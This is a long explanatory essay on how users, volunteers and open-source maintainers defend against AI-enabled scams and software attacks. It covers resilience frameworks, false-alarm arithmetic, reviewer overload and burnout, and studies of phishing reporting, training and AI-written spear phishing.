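# Distributed civilian defence against AI misuse: when users, volunteers and open-source maintainers can carry it, and when they burn out

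## What distributed civilian defence is and who proposes it

Distributed civilian defence means that many people outside the state's security services, most of them unpaid, detect and report attacks and repair the damage. Where the attacks involve artificial intelligence, these people include users who report scams, volunteers who help hospitals and towns after they are hacked, Wikipedia editors who remove fabrications, and programmers who maintain open-source software. People did all of this before language models existed. AI has since made it easier both to attack and to send in reports, and some plans for living with powerful AI rely on civilians to handle the attacks and the reports.

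Suppose a criminal group wants to steal card numbers from the patients of a small-town clinic. The clinic's booking site relies on a free software library, which is reusable code that thousands of other sites also use. A flaw in the library lets an outsider read the appointment list and alter the site's pages. The group adds a false payment form to the site, then uses a language model to write to each patient, in the patient's own language, about an unpaid fee for an appointment that really took place. The link leads to the clinic's true address, so the usual advice to check the address doesn't help.

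A patient encounters the attack first, remembers paying in March, and rings the clinic to complain. The clinic has no security staff, so it calls in a volunteer responder, perhaps from a volunteer cyber corps run by an American state. The responder takes the site offline, works out how the attackers got in and restores a clean copy. This fixes one clinic's site, but the flaw is still in the library. The person who can fix it there may be a programmer who maintains the library in the evenings and learns of the problem from a stranger's e-mail. If he believes the e-mail, finds the fault and publishes a correction, every site that installs it is protected from this attack.

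### Adapting to AI as well as limiting it

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to place distributed civilian defence among society's other responses to AI. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it diffuses to users, one of them uses it in a way that could do damage, an initial harm follows, and the harm then has a wider impact. Bernardi and colleagues call measures that act on development or diffusion capability-modifying. For example, a company might train its model to refuse certain requests or release it only through an interface it can monitor. Adaptation acts on the later stages, reducing the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They compare this to climate policy, which includes both cutting emissions and adjusting to the warming that happens anyway.

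They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Avoidance makes the harmful use harder or more costly, defence makes it less likely to succeed once someone attempts it, and remedy limits the damage that follows the initial harm. Their running example is a criminal who uses AI to write targeted phishing messages to a company's staff. The company can keep staff names and contact details private (avoidance), train staff and flag suspicious emails (defence), or leave misleading documents on its servers so that a thief cannot trust what they steal (remedy).

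Under this scheme, the patient who sees through the message is defending, and the volunteer who restores the site is mostly remedying. Fixing the library counts as defence because Bernardi and colleagues classify detecting and patching software faults that way, though the fix comes too late for patients who have already entered their card numbers. Civilians can do little about avoidance, which depends on measures that require a legislature or a platform, such as criminal penalties and identity checks for new accounts. Distributed civilian defence therefore consists almost entirely of defence and remedy.

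Societal resilience, in the same framework, is a society's capacity to adapt, meaning its ability to keep identifying risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring whether they worked. A society that knows what to do may still lack the people to do it. Bernardi and colleagues warn in general terms that AI may raise problems faster than institutions can respond. Their scheme sorts measures by where they act on the chain, but it does not specify who does the work, how many hours it takes or what happens when those people tire.

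### Why prevention alone looks insufficient

Part of the argument for adaptation is that a given AI capability becomes cheaper to build over time. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-3 took at least $4.6 million of computing in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic offered the same performance for about a tenth of that. As the price falls, more and smaller groups can build the same capability, and government supervision of all of them would be impractical and probably objectionable to citizens.

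The other part concerns open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and some developers let anyone download them. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) say in *Beyond the Binary* that these models come with "no undo button", and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* why nobody can reverse such a release. Hosting sites can delete a dangerous model, which stops many casual users, but determined users will find a copy elsewhere. The developer cannot force a fix onto copies people already have, and users with the weights can also remove the safeguards.

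Even developers of open models accept much of this. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, an advisory group, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases such models. They state that an open release moves the capacity for oversight and mitigation from the developer to everyone downstream, and they list societal resilience among the four things to weigh when judging how much harm a release could do. They also note that defenders can run open models on their own machines to look for software faults or respond to a break-in without depending on a few suppliers.

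*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) puts open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the closed frontier. If that gap holds, models with removable safeguards will be able to do within about a year whatever closed, guarded models can do today. The 2026 edition made societal resilience a fourth pillar of safety research, alongside risk assessment, development and control, because growing misuse had shown that prevention was not enough. It also reports that new AI systems had abruptly increased the number of real faults found in some critical software by more than 1000%, which matters to the programmer in the example because somebody has to deal with each fault.

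All of this supports adaptation, but it doesn't show that volunteers should carry it out. Özcan and colleagues, for instance, conclude that developers should open their models only on credible evidence of safety, with public and institutional readiness as reinforcement.

The resilience chapter of the *International AI Safety Report* is similarly broad about who should act, and it makes no policy recommendations. It describes resilience as the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks, and gives examples of each. A society might resist AI-assisted cyberattacks with stronger log-ins, absorb them by isolating infected machines, recover using offline backups, and adapt by collecting reports of what went wrong. Bengio, Clare and colleagues say there is little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against AI, and their examples come from precedents that did not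 involve AI.

They also explain that money is short because the benefits of resilience spread across everybody, so no single party has much reason to pay for it. A fund for societal resilience set up by Microsoft and OpenAI holds $2 million, and a British government programme of seed grants totals up to £4 million. By comparison, private investment in generative AI came to $33.9 billion in 2024 alone. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of the causes that money will support. Unpaid people tend to fill such gaps, whether or not anyone planned it.

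### The case for decentralised defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants decentralised defence on principle. The title of his *d/acc* (2025) stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin argues that society should speed up technologies that protect better than they harm, and should prefer those that give no extra power to a central authority. Where attack is easier than defence, he expects either a catastrophe or a protector who takes power and keeps it permanently. He also thinks central authorities are often a source of risk themselves, citing, for example, the World Health Organization's long failure to acknowledge that Covid was airborne.

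Buterin sums up the preference as "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves" in *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a scenario in which a superhuman AI wipes out humanity by 2030. Hunting down every attacker would take universal surveillance, which a powerful AI could use for its own ends. Protecting potential victims might instead involve an AI that runs on a person's own device, acts in that person's interest, and checks links, payment addresses and rumours before they do damage. A Taiwanese app called Message Checker already does a simple version of this. For software, Buterin expects defenders to win in the long run, because developers with good enough bug-finding tools would catch flaws before releasing their code. He grants that, in the meantime, an attacker who alone had such a tool would find plenty of flaws.

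Buterin's proposal requires fairly little of ordinary people. *d/acc* includes an imagined pandemic in 2042 that disappears within two months. Widespread air filtering has already cut transmission heavily, and 60% of people do the rest by putting on a mask when a pocket air tester detects the virus and staying home if they test positive. This scenario supports decentralised equipment and a few simple habits much more than it supports a system that needs thousands of people to keep reading, checking and fixing things in their spare time.

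Buterin and his critics in AI safety disagree mainly about time. Responding to an earlier version of his argument, the critics said that good defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligent AI might be only a few years away, so someone also had to slow the dangerous work down. Buterin calls this the most compelling objection he received. He proposes making people legally liable for the harm their AI does. If that proves too weak, he would prepare a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, which civilians could not do themselves.

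In *Resilience for a Digital Age*, Citron and Eichensehr, law professors at the University of Virginia concerned with American national security, make a more modest argument. They favour resilience because it does not depend on predicting the threat correctly. Just before Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, for example, Ukraine changed its law to allow critical government data in the cloud, and it quickly moved important databases to servers abroad. When Russia then struck data centres, the government kept working, and the same copies would have helped after a fire or a flood. A country can take such steps without changing an enemy's mind, and its political parties can agree on them even if they disagree about who the enemy is.

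But Citron and Eichensehr warn against leaving defence to individuals. They want governments, companies and other institutions to do most of the work, and they point to the failure of American privacy law, which relied on consumers to protect themselves by reading notices and making choices. They see the same mistake when people blame an employee for clicking on a phishing link and overlook the employer who never trained her.

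Defenders can also become targets. Citron and Eichensehr describe two researchers who study disinformation. Nina Jankowicz faced threats and deepfake pornography after she took charge of a new board at the Department of Homeland Security. The government closed the board, she resigned, and her former employer gave her no support. Kate Starbird, a professor at the University of Washington, faced a similar campaign but had her university's support. Two cases can't prove much, but they suggest that how long people can keep up this work depends partly on the support they get.

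### The case for machines, vendors and the state

Other writers would rather not depend on alert citizens. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) calls for a "digital immune system" of AI that learns what normal activity looks like, detects departures from it and contains them before any human notices a problem. Banks already flag fraudulent payments within milliseconds this way. Nouri wants the US government to fund similar systems for power grids, DNA synthesis and social media. A coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry would test them, and small utilities, schools and local governments would get validated tools with instructions. At the clinic, such software would detect the altered payment page and block it, ideally before the patient opened her mail.

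The main strength of this proposal is speed. A language model can write a thousand messages in the time it takes a person to become suspicious of one. A vendor that hosts its own product can also fix it for every customer at once, while a fix to an open-source library protects only the sites that install it.

The same reach makes a vendor's mistakes dangerous. Citron and Eichensehr recount how a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software severely disrupted flights across the United States in July 2024. Nouri accepts that defensive AI embedded in critical infrastructure would itself need protection against tampering, and that current tools are not keeping up with AI-generated disinformation. Bengio, Clare and colleagues add that a tool for finding software faults may help attackers as well as defenders.

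Centralised defence would also still involve volunteers, because commercial software, including security products, contains a great deal of open-source code. A flaw in a free library can affect the vendor's customers as easily as the clinic's patients. Automation would certainly take over some of the work. The disagreement that matters for civilian defence is about how much work would be left and whether enough people would be there to do it.

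### Report, triage and repair

That work has three stages: reporting, triage and repair. A report is a claim by a user, volunteer or researcher that something is an attack, a fabrication or a flaw. Triage means checking reports to decide which are real and how urgent they are. Repair ends the harm, for example through a patch, a deletion or a restored system. The patient's phone call was a report, and somebody at the clinic had to decide whether she was right or had forgotten a bill before it made sense to call for help.

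A vulnerability is a fault that an attacker can exploit. An ordinary bug may crash a program or print the wrong date, but an attacker can't exploit it, and much of triage is telling the two apart. The maintainer of an open-source program (one whose code anyone may read, use and change) decides what goes into it and fixes its faults, often without pay. Under coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a vulnerability reports it privately and gives the maintainer time to fix it before publication, commonly 90 days, because publishing first would show attackers how to exploit it. Most confirmed vulnerabilities in widely used software then receive a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures. The clinic's volunteer can look up the entry and check whether the booking site runs an affected version.

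Coordinated disclosure works only if the private reports are worth a maintainer's time. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, have found that AI puts this in doubt. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) compares machine-written contributions to a denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker sends a server more requests than it can answer. Maintainers have to deal one at a time with contributions that arrive at the scale of a whole platform. Refusing outside contributions brings relief, but it also keeps out future maintainers, who start as outside contributors.

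The stages draw on different numbers of people. Almost anyone can report a suspicious message, but far fewer people can tell whether a claimed vulnerability is real. A small library may have only one person who knows the code well enough to repair it and has the right to publish the fix. AI can help at each stage, by drafting reports, filtering them or proposing patches, but help at one stage can create more work at the next. The question is which stage runs out of people first when attacks and reports both multiply.

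## The arithmetic of false alarms and overloaded reviewers

Triage tends to come under pressure first, and did even before language models existed. Attacks are rare compared with the harmless things that resemble them, so even careful people report far more false alarms than real attacks, and someone has to read every report.

### Why most reports are wrong

Suppose the residents of a town receive 1,000,000 messages in a month, of which 100 are malicious. They flag 70% of the malicious messages and only 1% of the harmless ones. This produces 70 correct reports and 9,999 false alarms (1% of the 999,900 harmless messages). Reviewers therefore receive 10,069 reports, and the precision (the share of reports that are correct) is about 0.7%.

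Bayes' rule gives the general form of this calculation:

P(malicious | flagged) = P(flagged | malicious) × P(malicious) ÷ P(flagged)

Suppose one message in 10,000 is malicious, and 70% of malicious messages and 1% of harmless ones are flagged. The chance that a message is both malicious and flagged is 0.7 × 0.0001, or 0.00007. The chance that a message is flagged at all is 0.00007 + 0.01 × 0.9999, or 0.010069. Dividing the first by the second shows that about 0.7% of flagged messages are malicious. People tend to forget the base rate, the share of all messages that are malicious, when they judge how reliable a warning is. If each report takes five minutes to check, reviewers spend about twelve hours for every real attack they confirm.

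Getting better at spotting attacks barely changes this. If the residents flagged every malicious message, precision would rise only to 1%. If they instead wrongly flagged only one harmless message in a thousand, it would rise to 6.5%. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same point about software that detects network break-ins. He assumed a small network with 1,000,000 log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. If a detector caught 70% of those records and wrongly flagged one harmless record in 100,000, 58% of its alarms would be genuine. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, about 2% would be genuine. Axelsson expected the person on duty to learn to ignore every alarm, even with enough time to investigate them all.

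Real security teams face a similar problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) cites measurements from one company's security centre, which received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% of them were true attacks, another 27% were attempts that failed, and 49% correctly identified activity that had a legitimate business reason. A wrong report is therefore not always careless. For example, a clinic's genuine payment reminder looks like a scam because scammers copy payment reminders.

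### When agreement helps

Suppose three people read each message, and reviewers see only those that at least two of them flag. A malicious message then reaches the reviewers with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 + 0.7³ = 0.784, so they see about 78 attacks. For a harmless message the probability is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.000298, which produces about 298 false reports. Precision rises from 0.7% to about 21%, and the checking time per real attack falls from twelve hours to 24 minutes. Giving more weight to skilled readers can improve on a plain vote.

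Multiplying the probabilities this way assumes that the readers make mistakes independently. Suppose instead that one harmless message in a thousand looks so odd that all three readers flag it, while each reader's overall rate of false flags stays at 1%. About 1,240 false reports now get through, and precision drops to 6%. If all three readers paste each message into the same AI tool and accept its verdict, they flag the same 70 attacks and 9,999 harmless messages as one reader would alone.

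Attackers can also cause shared errors deliberately. A criminal can rewrite a message until a popular tool passes it, and it will then get past everyone who relies on that tool. A message that exploits a common human weakness, such as fear of losing a medical appointment, can fool many readers even if they use no tool. When a language model writes a different message to each victim, the victim may be the only person who sees it, which leaves nobody else to confirm their judgment.

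Using several different AI tools helps less than one might hope. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other. He estimated how many independent votes the panel was worth with this formula:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Adding more similar models could not raise that above about 2.6. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with roughly 0.02% for independent judges. Panels of ten human annotators were equivalent to between four and six independent votes, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable. The sentence puzzles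 often had debatable answers, so the figures may not carry over to scam messages.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had made them, so better tools could leave a crowd with fewer independent opinions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

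This makes people with separate information especially valuable. The clinic patient, for example, remembered having paid, and a general scam detector could not have had that information.

### Waiting for a reviewer

Each report takes a reviewer's time, whatever the precision. Suppose an average of λ reports arrive each week and a single reviewer can check μ. Utilisation, the incoming work divided by the work the reviewer can do, is λ/μ. In the simplest queueing model, reports arrive at random, checking times vary, and the reviewer takes reports in order. The mean time from a report's arrival to its decision is then 1/(μ − λ) weeks.

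If a reviewer can check 10 reports a week and receives 8, the average report gets a decision half a week after it arrives. At 9.5 reports a week the average delay is two weeks, and at 9.9 it is ten. The delay rises steeply because the reviewer cannot save idle hours from a quiet week for a busy one.

When reports arrive faster than the reviewer can handle them (a utilisation above 1), the backlog grows without limit. If 12 reports arrive each week and the reviewer can handle 10, the backlog grows by two a week and reaches 104 after a year. A report arriving then would wait more than ten weeks. Capping the reviewer's hours protects the reviewer, but as *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out in a proposal for reviewing AI output, a cap does not by itself limit the backlog.

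Overloaded reviewers are likely to start skipping things. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) models this in scientific reviewing, where half of the submitted claims get checked if they need twice the checking effort available. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show that skipping can be rational, since checking one item delays everything behind it. In one of their simulations, as risky AI drafts became more common and the queue grew more congested, the reviewer's best policy shifted from checking any draft with more than an 11% chance of error to checking only those above 33%. An attacker could exploit this by flooding a project with false reports before using a real flaw.

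### When volunteers quit

Overload may also reduce the number of reviewers. Suppose ten volunteers can each handle 5 reports a week and together receive 45. Their capacity is 50, so utilisation is 0.9. Because the volunteers share a queue, reports wait less than the single-reviewer formula predicts, but waits still grow without limit as utilisation approaches 1.

If one volunteer leaves, capacity falls to 45 and utilisation reaches 1, so the team has no slack to clear the backlog from a bad week. If a second leaves, capacity falls to 40 and the backlog grows by 5 reports a week, unless the remaining eight volunteers each do 5.6. If the strain drives out a third, the backlog grows by 10 a week, although the number of incoming reports has not changed. Returning to the original utilisation with seven volunteers would mean cutting reports to about 32 a week.

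This model assumes that overload drives people out and that those who stay take on the extra work. Research on alert fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after receiving too many, is relevant to the first assumption. Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, gave one group security alarms of which 50% were false and another group alarms of which 86% were false. The second group worked 40% more slowly and had 47% lower precision, but it was not significantly worse at catching real attacks. The loss of precision is weak evidence of fatigue because the higher share of false alarms could explain it alone, though it explains the slowdown less easily. Someone who accepts 80% of true alarms and 20% of false ones would see precision fall from 80% to 39% with no change in skill.

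In medicine, a larger study by Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, examined more than a million reminders that software had shown to 112 clinicians. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept one. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and responses to new reminders did not fade over time. The study was observational, but it suggests that frequent and repeated reminders do more harm than a heavy workload itself. This gives volunteer teams a reason to merge duplicate reports before anyone reads them.

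Thirty of the 48 studies of alerts reviewed in *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* also found mainly negative effects, and in some cases staff switched the alarms off. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) links burnout among security analysts to workload, weak management support and false alarms. It also cites a study in which analysts pointed to conflicts with management and did not see false alarms as a primary issue.

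A reviewer can ignore alerts without being close to quitting. *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* quotes a mentor who said that several groups within the Python community were taking a year off because of burnout. But maintainers also leave for other reasons, including new jobs, lost interest and lack of peer support (*Sustaining Maintenance Labor for Healthy Open Source Software Projects through Human Infrastructure*, 2024). *Why Do Volunteer Content Moderators Quit?* (2022) reports that volunteer moderators of online groups were distressed by struggles with fellow moderators and harmful team leaders, as well as by lack of time. In a survey of 543 crisis-line volunteers, personal background, work demands and organisational demands together explained only 16% of the variation in distress (*How Demanding Is Volunteer Work at a Crisis Line?*).

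These surveys may understate the problem. *BurnRiSc* (2026), which looks for signs of burnout in public software records, notes that the most exhausted contributors and those who have already left are the least likely to answer a questionnaire.

The second assumption, that the remaining people take on the extra work, fits nursing fairly well. *Association of Work Schedules With Nurse Turnover* describes a "shortage-turnover cycle" in which understaffing burns out the nurses who stay, and nurses interviewed in Iran for *Explaining the consequences of missed nursing care from the perspective of nurses* gave much the same account. But a volunteer can leave an e-mail unanswered more easily than a hospital can turn patients away. *Sources of Underproduction in Open Source Software* (2024) cites a study of eight projects in which the remaining developers tended not to take over departing colleagues'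 code. That spares the people who stay but leaves part of the software unmaintained.

A project can suffer lasting damage when one person leaves, even if nobody follows. Gentoo, a volunteer-built version of the Linux operating system, came to depend on a single contributor to process its bug reports, and she left unexpectedly in March 2008. Zanetti, Scholtes and colleagues (2013), in *The Rise and Fall of a Central Contributor*, analysed about 140,000 reports covering ten years. They found that the project had handled bugs better while she was active, and that her departure did lasting harm to its efficiency and response times. Other projects recover. *TwoStepDemocracy* (2026) cites a survey of 1,932 popular projects in which 315 had lost their developers and 128 of those were revived by new developers.

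None of these studies follows a volunteer team through the whole cycle, in which more reports lead to departures and those departures lead to others. The evidence supports treating this cycle as a real danger for teams that feel obliged to answer every report. Teams that feel free to ignore reports are more likely to leave real attacks unanswered than to lose members this way.

### Which costs AI changes

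AI can lower the cost of attacking, reporting, checking and repairing. Their combined effect on a team that does both triage and repair follows from a small extension of the queue model:

utilisation = R × (c + p × r) ÷ H

R is the number of reports a week, c the hours needed to check one, p the precision (the share of reports that are real), r the hours needed to repair a real problem, and H the hours the team has each week. The table uses invented figures for a team with 40 hours a week. At the start, the team receives 20 reports a week, of which 10% are real. Each report takes one hour to check, and each real problem takes five more hours to repair.

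| Situation | Hours of work a week | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 30 | 0.75 |
| Reports double, and all the extra ones are false | 50 | 1.25 |
| The same, but checking takes half as long | 30 | 0.75 |
| Reports stay at 20, but half are real | 70 | 1.75 |
| The same, but a repair takes one hour | 30 | 0.75 |

Reports that are quick to produce are dangerous because they shift the work of checking from the sender to the reviewer. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (2026) therefore treats reviewers' time as a shared resource and asks contributors to verify their own work before submitting it. Where a project pays bounties, even a quick guess may be worth sending. AI also produces supporting evidence that takes time to check. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) found that maintainers rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, the test cases meant to trigger a reported bug, compared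 with 5.14% of other reproducers.

More accurate reports can overload a team too, as the fourth row of the table shows, because they move the bottleneck from triage to repair. *Copilot or Culprit?* also quotes the Linux maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman, who saw AI submissions shift from low-quality ones to "real reports".

AI can help with checking, but Bartolucci and Vivo show that it can keep an overloaded team from falling behind only if reviewing its output and correcting the errors that slip through takes less time, on average, than doing the job by hand. In their main example, a task takes an hour by hand and half an hour to review with AI, but 15% of the AI-assisted tasks come back for long corrections, which raises the average to 51 minutes. By their formula, a team with 10% more work than it can handle would have to route about 61% of its tasks through the AI to stop falling behind.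 With 18% more work, even routing every task through it would not be enough. For a team at half load, the AI would lengthen the average wait from 33 to 42 minutes, because the occasional long correction delays every task behind it.

Cheaper attacks would add much more to repair work than to triage. If 1,000 of the town's million messages were malicious instead of 100, reports would rise by only 6% and precision would improve to 6.5%, but the number of confirmed attacks to deal with would rise from 70 to 700. AI could also make each attack more convincing, so that fewer people flagged it.

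Defence therefore keeps up with the threat when the hours of work per attack fall at least as fast as attacks multiply, or when new volunteers make up the difference. Faster checking and repair can together achieve this if reporters also check their own findings enough to keep false reports down. Shared repairs help most, because one fix to a library can stop a thousand attacks through the same flaw.

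## Ordinary users as detectors of scams, phishing and deepfakes

A scam report that leads someone to block a sender or remove a website protects everybody who has not yet opened the message, much as a fix to a software library protects everyone who installs it. This matters most for phishing, in which a criminal poses as somebody trustworthy to obtain passwords, card numbers or money. One alert recipient in a hundred may be enough, provided all hundred received much the same message.

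### From a report to a takedown

Britain runs a national version of this. Anyone can forward a suspicious email to the Suspicious Email Reporting Service, which the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched in April 2020. According to the NCSC's *Active Cyber Defence*, which covers 2022, the reports go to a contractor, Netcraft, which analyses them for links to malicious sites. The NCSC then tries to get those sites removed. It may also block the sender's address and warn the public about a common scam, according to *Phishing*, a page on the police site Report Fraud. In 2022, the malicious web addresses that people reported came down within six hours on average.

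By the end of September 2026 the NCSC's reporting service had received more than 58 million reports and removed 256,000 scams and 454,800 malicious web addresses. These totals come from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Suspicious Email Reporting Service*, a small sister scheme that forwards its residents' reports to the NCSC. In November 2025 the NCSC's *Phishing* put the totals at 48 million reports, 237,000 scams and 422,000 addresses. The first 48 million reports led to roughly one removed address per 114 reports, and the next 10 million to one per 305, though the second ratio is approximate because the totals are rounded. In 2022 the NCSC had also seen reports rise by a third without a matching rise in takedowns, and it thought the likely explanation was that more people were reporting the same attacks.

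Netcraft had also already found most of the reported malicious content by other means. Netcraft's *A Decade of Proactive Protection* (2026) reports 1.2 million takedowns for the NCSC in a year, with more than half of phishing addresses gone within an hour. Public reports thus supplement a professional search that would continue without them. They are most useful when they reveal something the search missed. The five-hundredth report of a known scam adds almost nothing, though it also takes almost no work to handle if software recognises the duplicate.

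About 437,000 people sent reports to the service in 2022, so it does not depend on a few overworked enthusiasts. The ten most active people sent more than 213,000 reports between them, but this was only 3% of the total.

British phone users can forward a suspicious text to the number 7726 or, on some phones, press a report button. These reports are more clearly useful, because any text that reaches a user has already passed the phone company's filter, and the company can use the report to update its rules. *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (Agarwal, Suarez-Tangil and Vasek, 2025) examined four months of reports to one large operator in 2024. About 1.2 million of them concerned texts, and removing duplicates left 530,555 messages. The researchers sorted these with a language model and checked its labels against a hand-labelled sample. About 40% were scams and 35% were spam, meaning unwanted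 advertising. Others were harmless, such as log-in codes sent to the wrong number.

A precision of 40% is far better than the 0.7% in the hypothetical town in the base-rate calculation, probably because most people don't report ordinary messages. But a person or an automated system still has to separate the scams from the other reports.

### Fifteen months of reports at one company

National totals cannot show how many recipients of a given scam report it, or whether they tire of reporting, so researchers have to send simulated scams to find out. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) studied a company with more than 56,000 employees that worked in logistics, finance and transport, among other areas. Between July 2019 and October 2020, the company sent eight simulated phishing emails at random times to each of 14,733 employees, and added a button to its email program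 for reporting suspicious messages. The employees knew that the company ran such exercises but not that they were in a study.

Employees clicked on 5.7% of the simulated phishing emails, but 32% of employees clicked at least once, and 25% went on to do something dangerous, such as entering a password. They reported 11,035 of the 117,864 simulated emails, or about 9%. Those who used computers for varied office work reported 22%, while shop and branch staff who mostly used one specialised program reported under 8%.

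About 10% of the reports arrived within five minutes of the email and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Lain and colleagues estimated that if a campaign reached 100 people in a firm of 1,000, between 8 and 25 would report it, one of them probably within five minutes. If only eight people reported it, each with a 10% chance of doing so that early, the chance of at least one report within five minutes would be only 57%.

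Lain and colleagues found that employees' reports were 68% accurate on average, or 79% if reports of spam count as correct. These figures evidently include the company's own test emails, which were malicious by design. Of the 7,191 other emails that employees reported, 3,531 were harmless and 2,371 were spam or unwanted newsletters, which leaves about 18% that were real attacks. So in ordinary use, reviewers could expect one real attack in every five or six reports.

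The company coped with the reports because a commercial tool processed them first, following the links and running slower, stricter checks than the main email filter could run on every email. Human staff decided only 689 of the 7,191 cases, about 1.5 a day, and overturned the tool's verdict 50 times. In the last five months, 918 reports of real phishing pointed to 252 large campaigns totalling 28,830 emails. A further 1,534 emails carried malware. On average, each useful report led to about 33 malicious emails that the company could, in principle, have removed from inboxes.

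Reporting did not fade over the fifteen months, which is encouraging, but the task was very light. Nine out of ten people who reported anything reported six emails or fewer, by pressing a button during paid working hours. A Wikipedia patroller or software maintainer may handle that many cases in a morning.

Lain and colleagues also found that employees reported more when the system told them they had caught a real attack. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because only people who had already caught one could receive that message, and they may have been keener reporters to begin with. Such feedback would still take little effort to try, but the British national service doesn't give it. Report Fraud tells the public that the NCSC acts on every message but cannot tell senders what it concluded.

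### What training achieves

Companies more often try to stop people clicking on phishing emails. Embedded training, a common method, sends an employee who falls for a simulated email straight to a page about the warning signs. In the fifteen-month experiment, half of the participants were assigned to receive such a page, with a video and quizzes they could skip, and the other half received nothing.

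The training group did worse. Its members performed 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 in the group without training, and 801 of them clicked on two or more simulated emails, compared with 647. Lain and colleagues suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. In a questionnaire afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it to mean that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 people completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

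The result from one company with one optional web page might be an exception. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran a larger test, described in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, at UC San Diego Health, a California hospital system, in 2023. Over eight months, 19,789 employees received simulated phishing emails drawn from a set of ten. Employees in a control group saw an error page when they clicked. Four other groups saw training, which was either a static page or an interactive exercise, and either general or about the email they had fallen for.

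Training helped only slightly here, with trained employees clicking 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The choice of bait mattered far more. Under 2% clicked on a fake request to reset an Outlook password, while almost 31% clicked on a supposed change to the vacation policy. The annual security training required of every employee made no detectable difference. People who had completed it in the past month clicked about as often as people who had not done it for over a year.

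Much of the problem is that few employees read the training. Over half of the sessions lasted less than ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive exercise were 19% less likely to click later than those who started one and gave up, though people who finish exercises may simply be more careful. Finishing several static pages was associated with more clicking.

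Embedded training also reaches only people who have just clicked, about one in ten staff in a typical month. Those who didn't click may not be any safer. In the first month 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the eighth month 56% had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided seven earlier emails.

A later experiment by Lain's group, which Ho and colleagues describe, suggests that training may help mainly by reminding people that phishing exists. Training reduced clicks slightly, but so did an email that only warned of consequences for failing the next test.

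A warning on the email itself can protect people much better than a training course. When the company in the fifteen-month experiment put a short banner above the simulated phishing emails saying that they looked suspicious, clicks fell from 3,964 to 1,427 in groups of equal size. A longer banner that gave reasons was not significantly more effective. The main weakness is that the banners appeared only on fake emails, so employees could learn to trust the warnings completely. A real filter would also flag some genuine emails, and people would learn to discount its warnings.

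Policy advice has been slow to reflect these findings. *When Robots Go Phishing*, a German Marshall Fund paper on AI and societal resilience, still recommends mandatory training and regular testing. That advice is partly defensible, because both experiments measured the effect of training by whether people clicked. A course that taught people to report quickly, even after a mistake, might be worth having even if it prevented no clicks.

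### When AI writes the message

All of those emails were written for large groups. Spear phishing, a more dangerous kind, uses facts about one person, such as their employer, a recent trip or a colleague's name. Researching each victim used to take criminals considerable time, which kept spear phishing relatively rare.

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, built a tool that did the whole job. It gathered information about each target, drew up a profile and wrote and sent the email. They compared the results across 101 participants:

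| Who wrote the email | Recipients who clicked |
|---|---|
| Generic phishing message | 12% |
| Human expert | 54% |
| AI alone | 54% |
| AI with a human helping | 56% |

With about 25 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a difference of ten or fifteen points between the AI and the expert. The gap between 12% and 54% is too large to be explained by the small sample, but it mostly measures the effect of tailoring, since the expert's emails did just as well. The AI lowered the cost of tailoring, so a criminal can now have expert-quality research for every name on a list.

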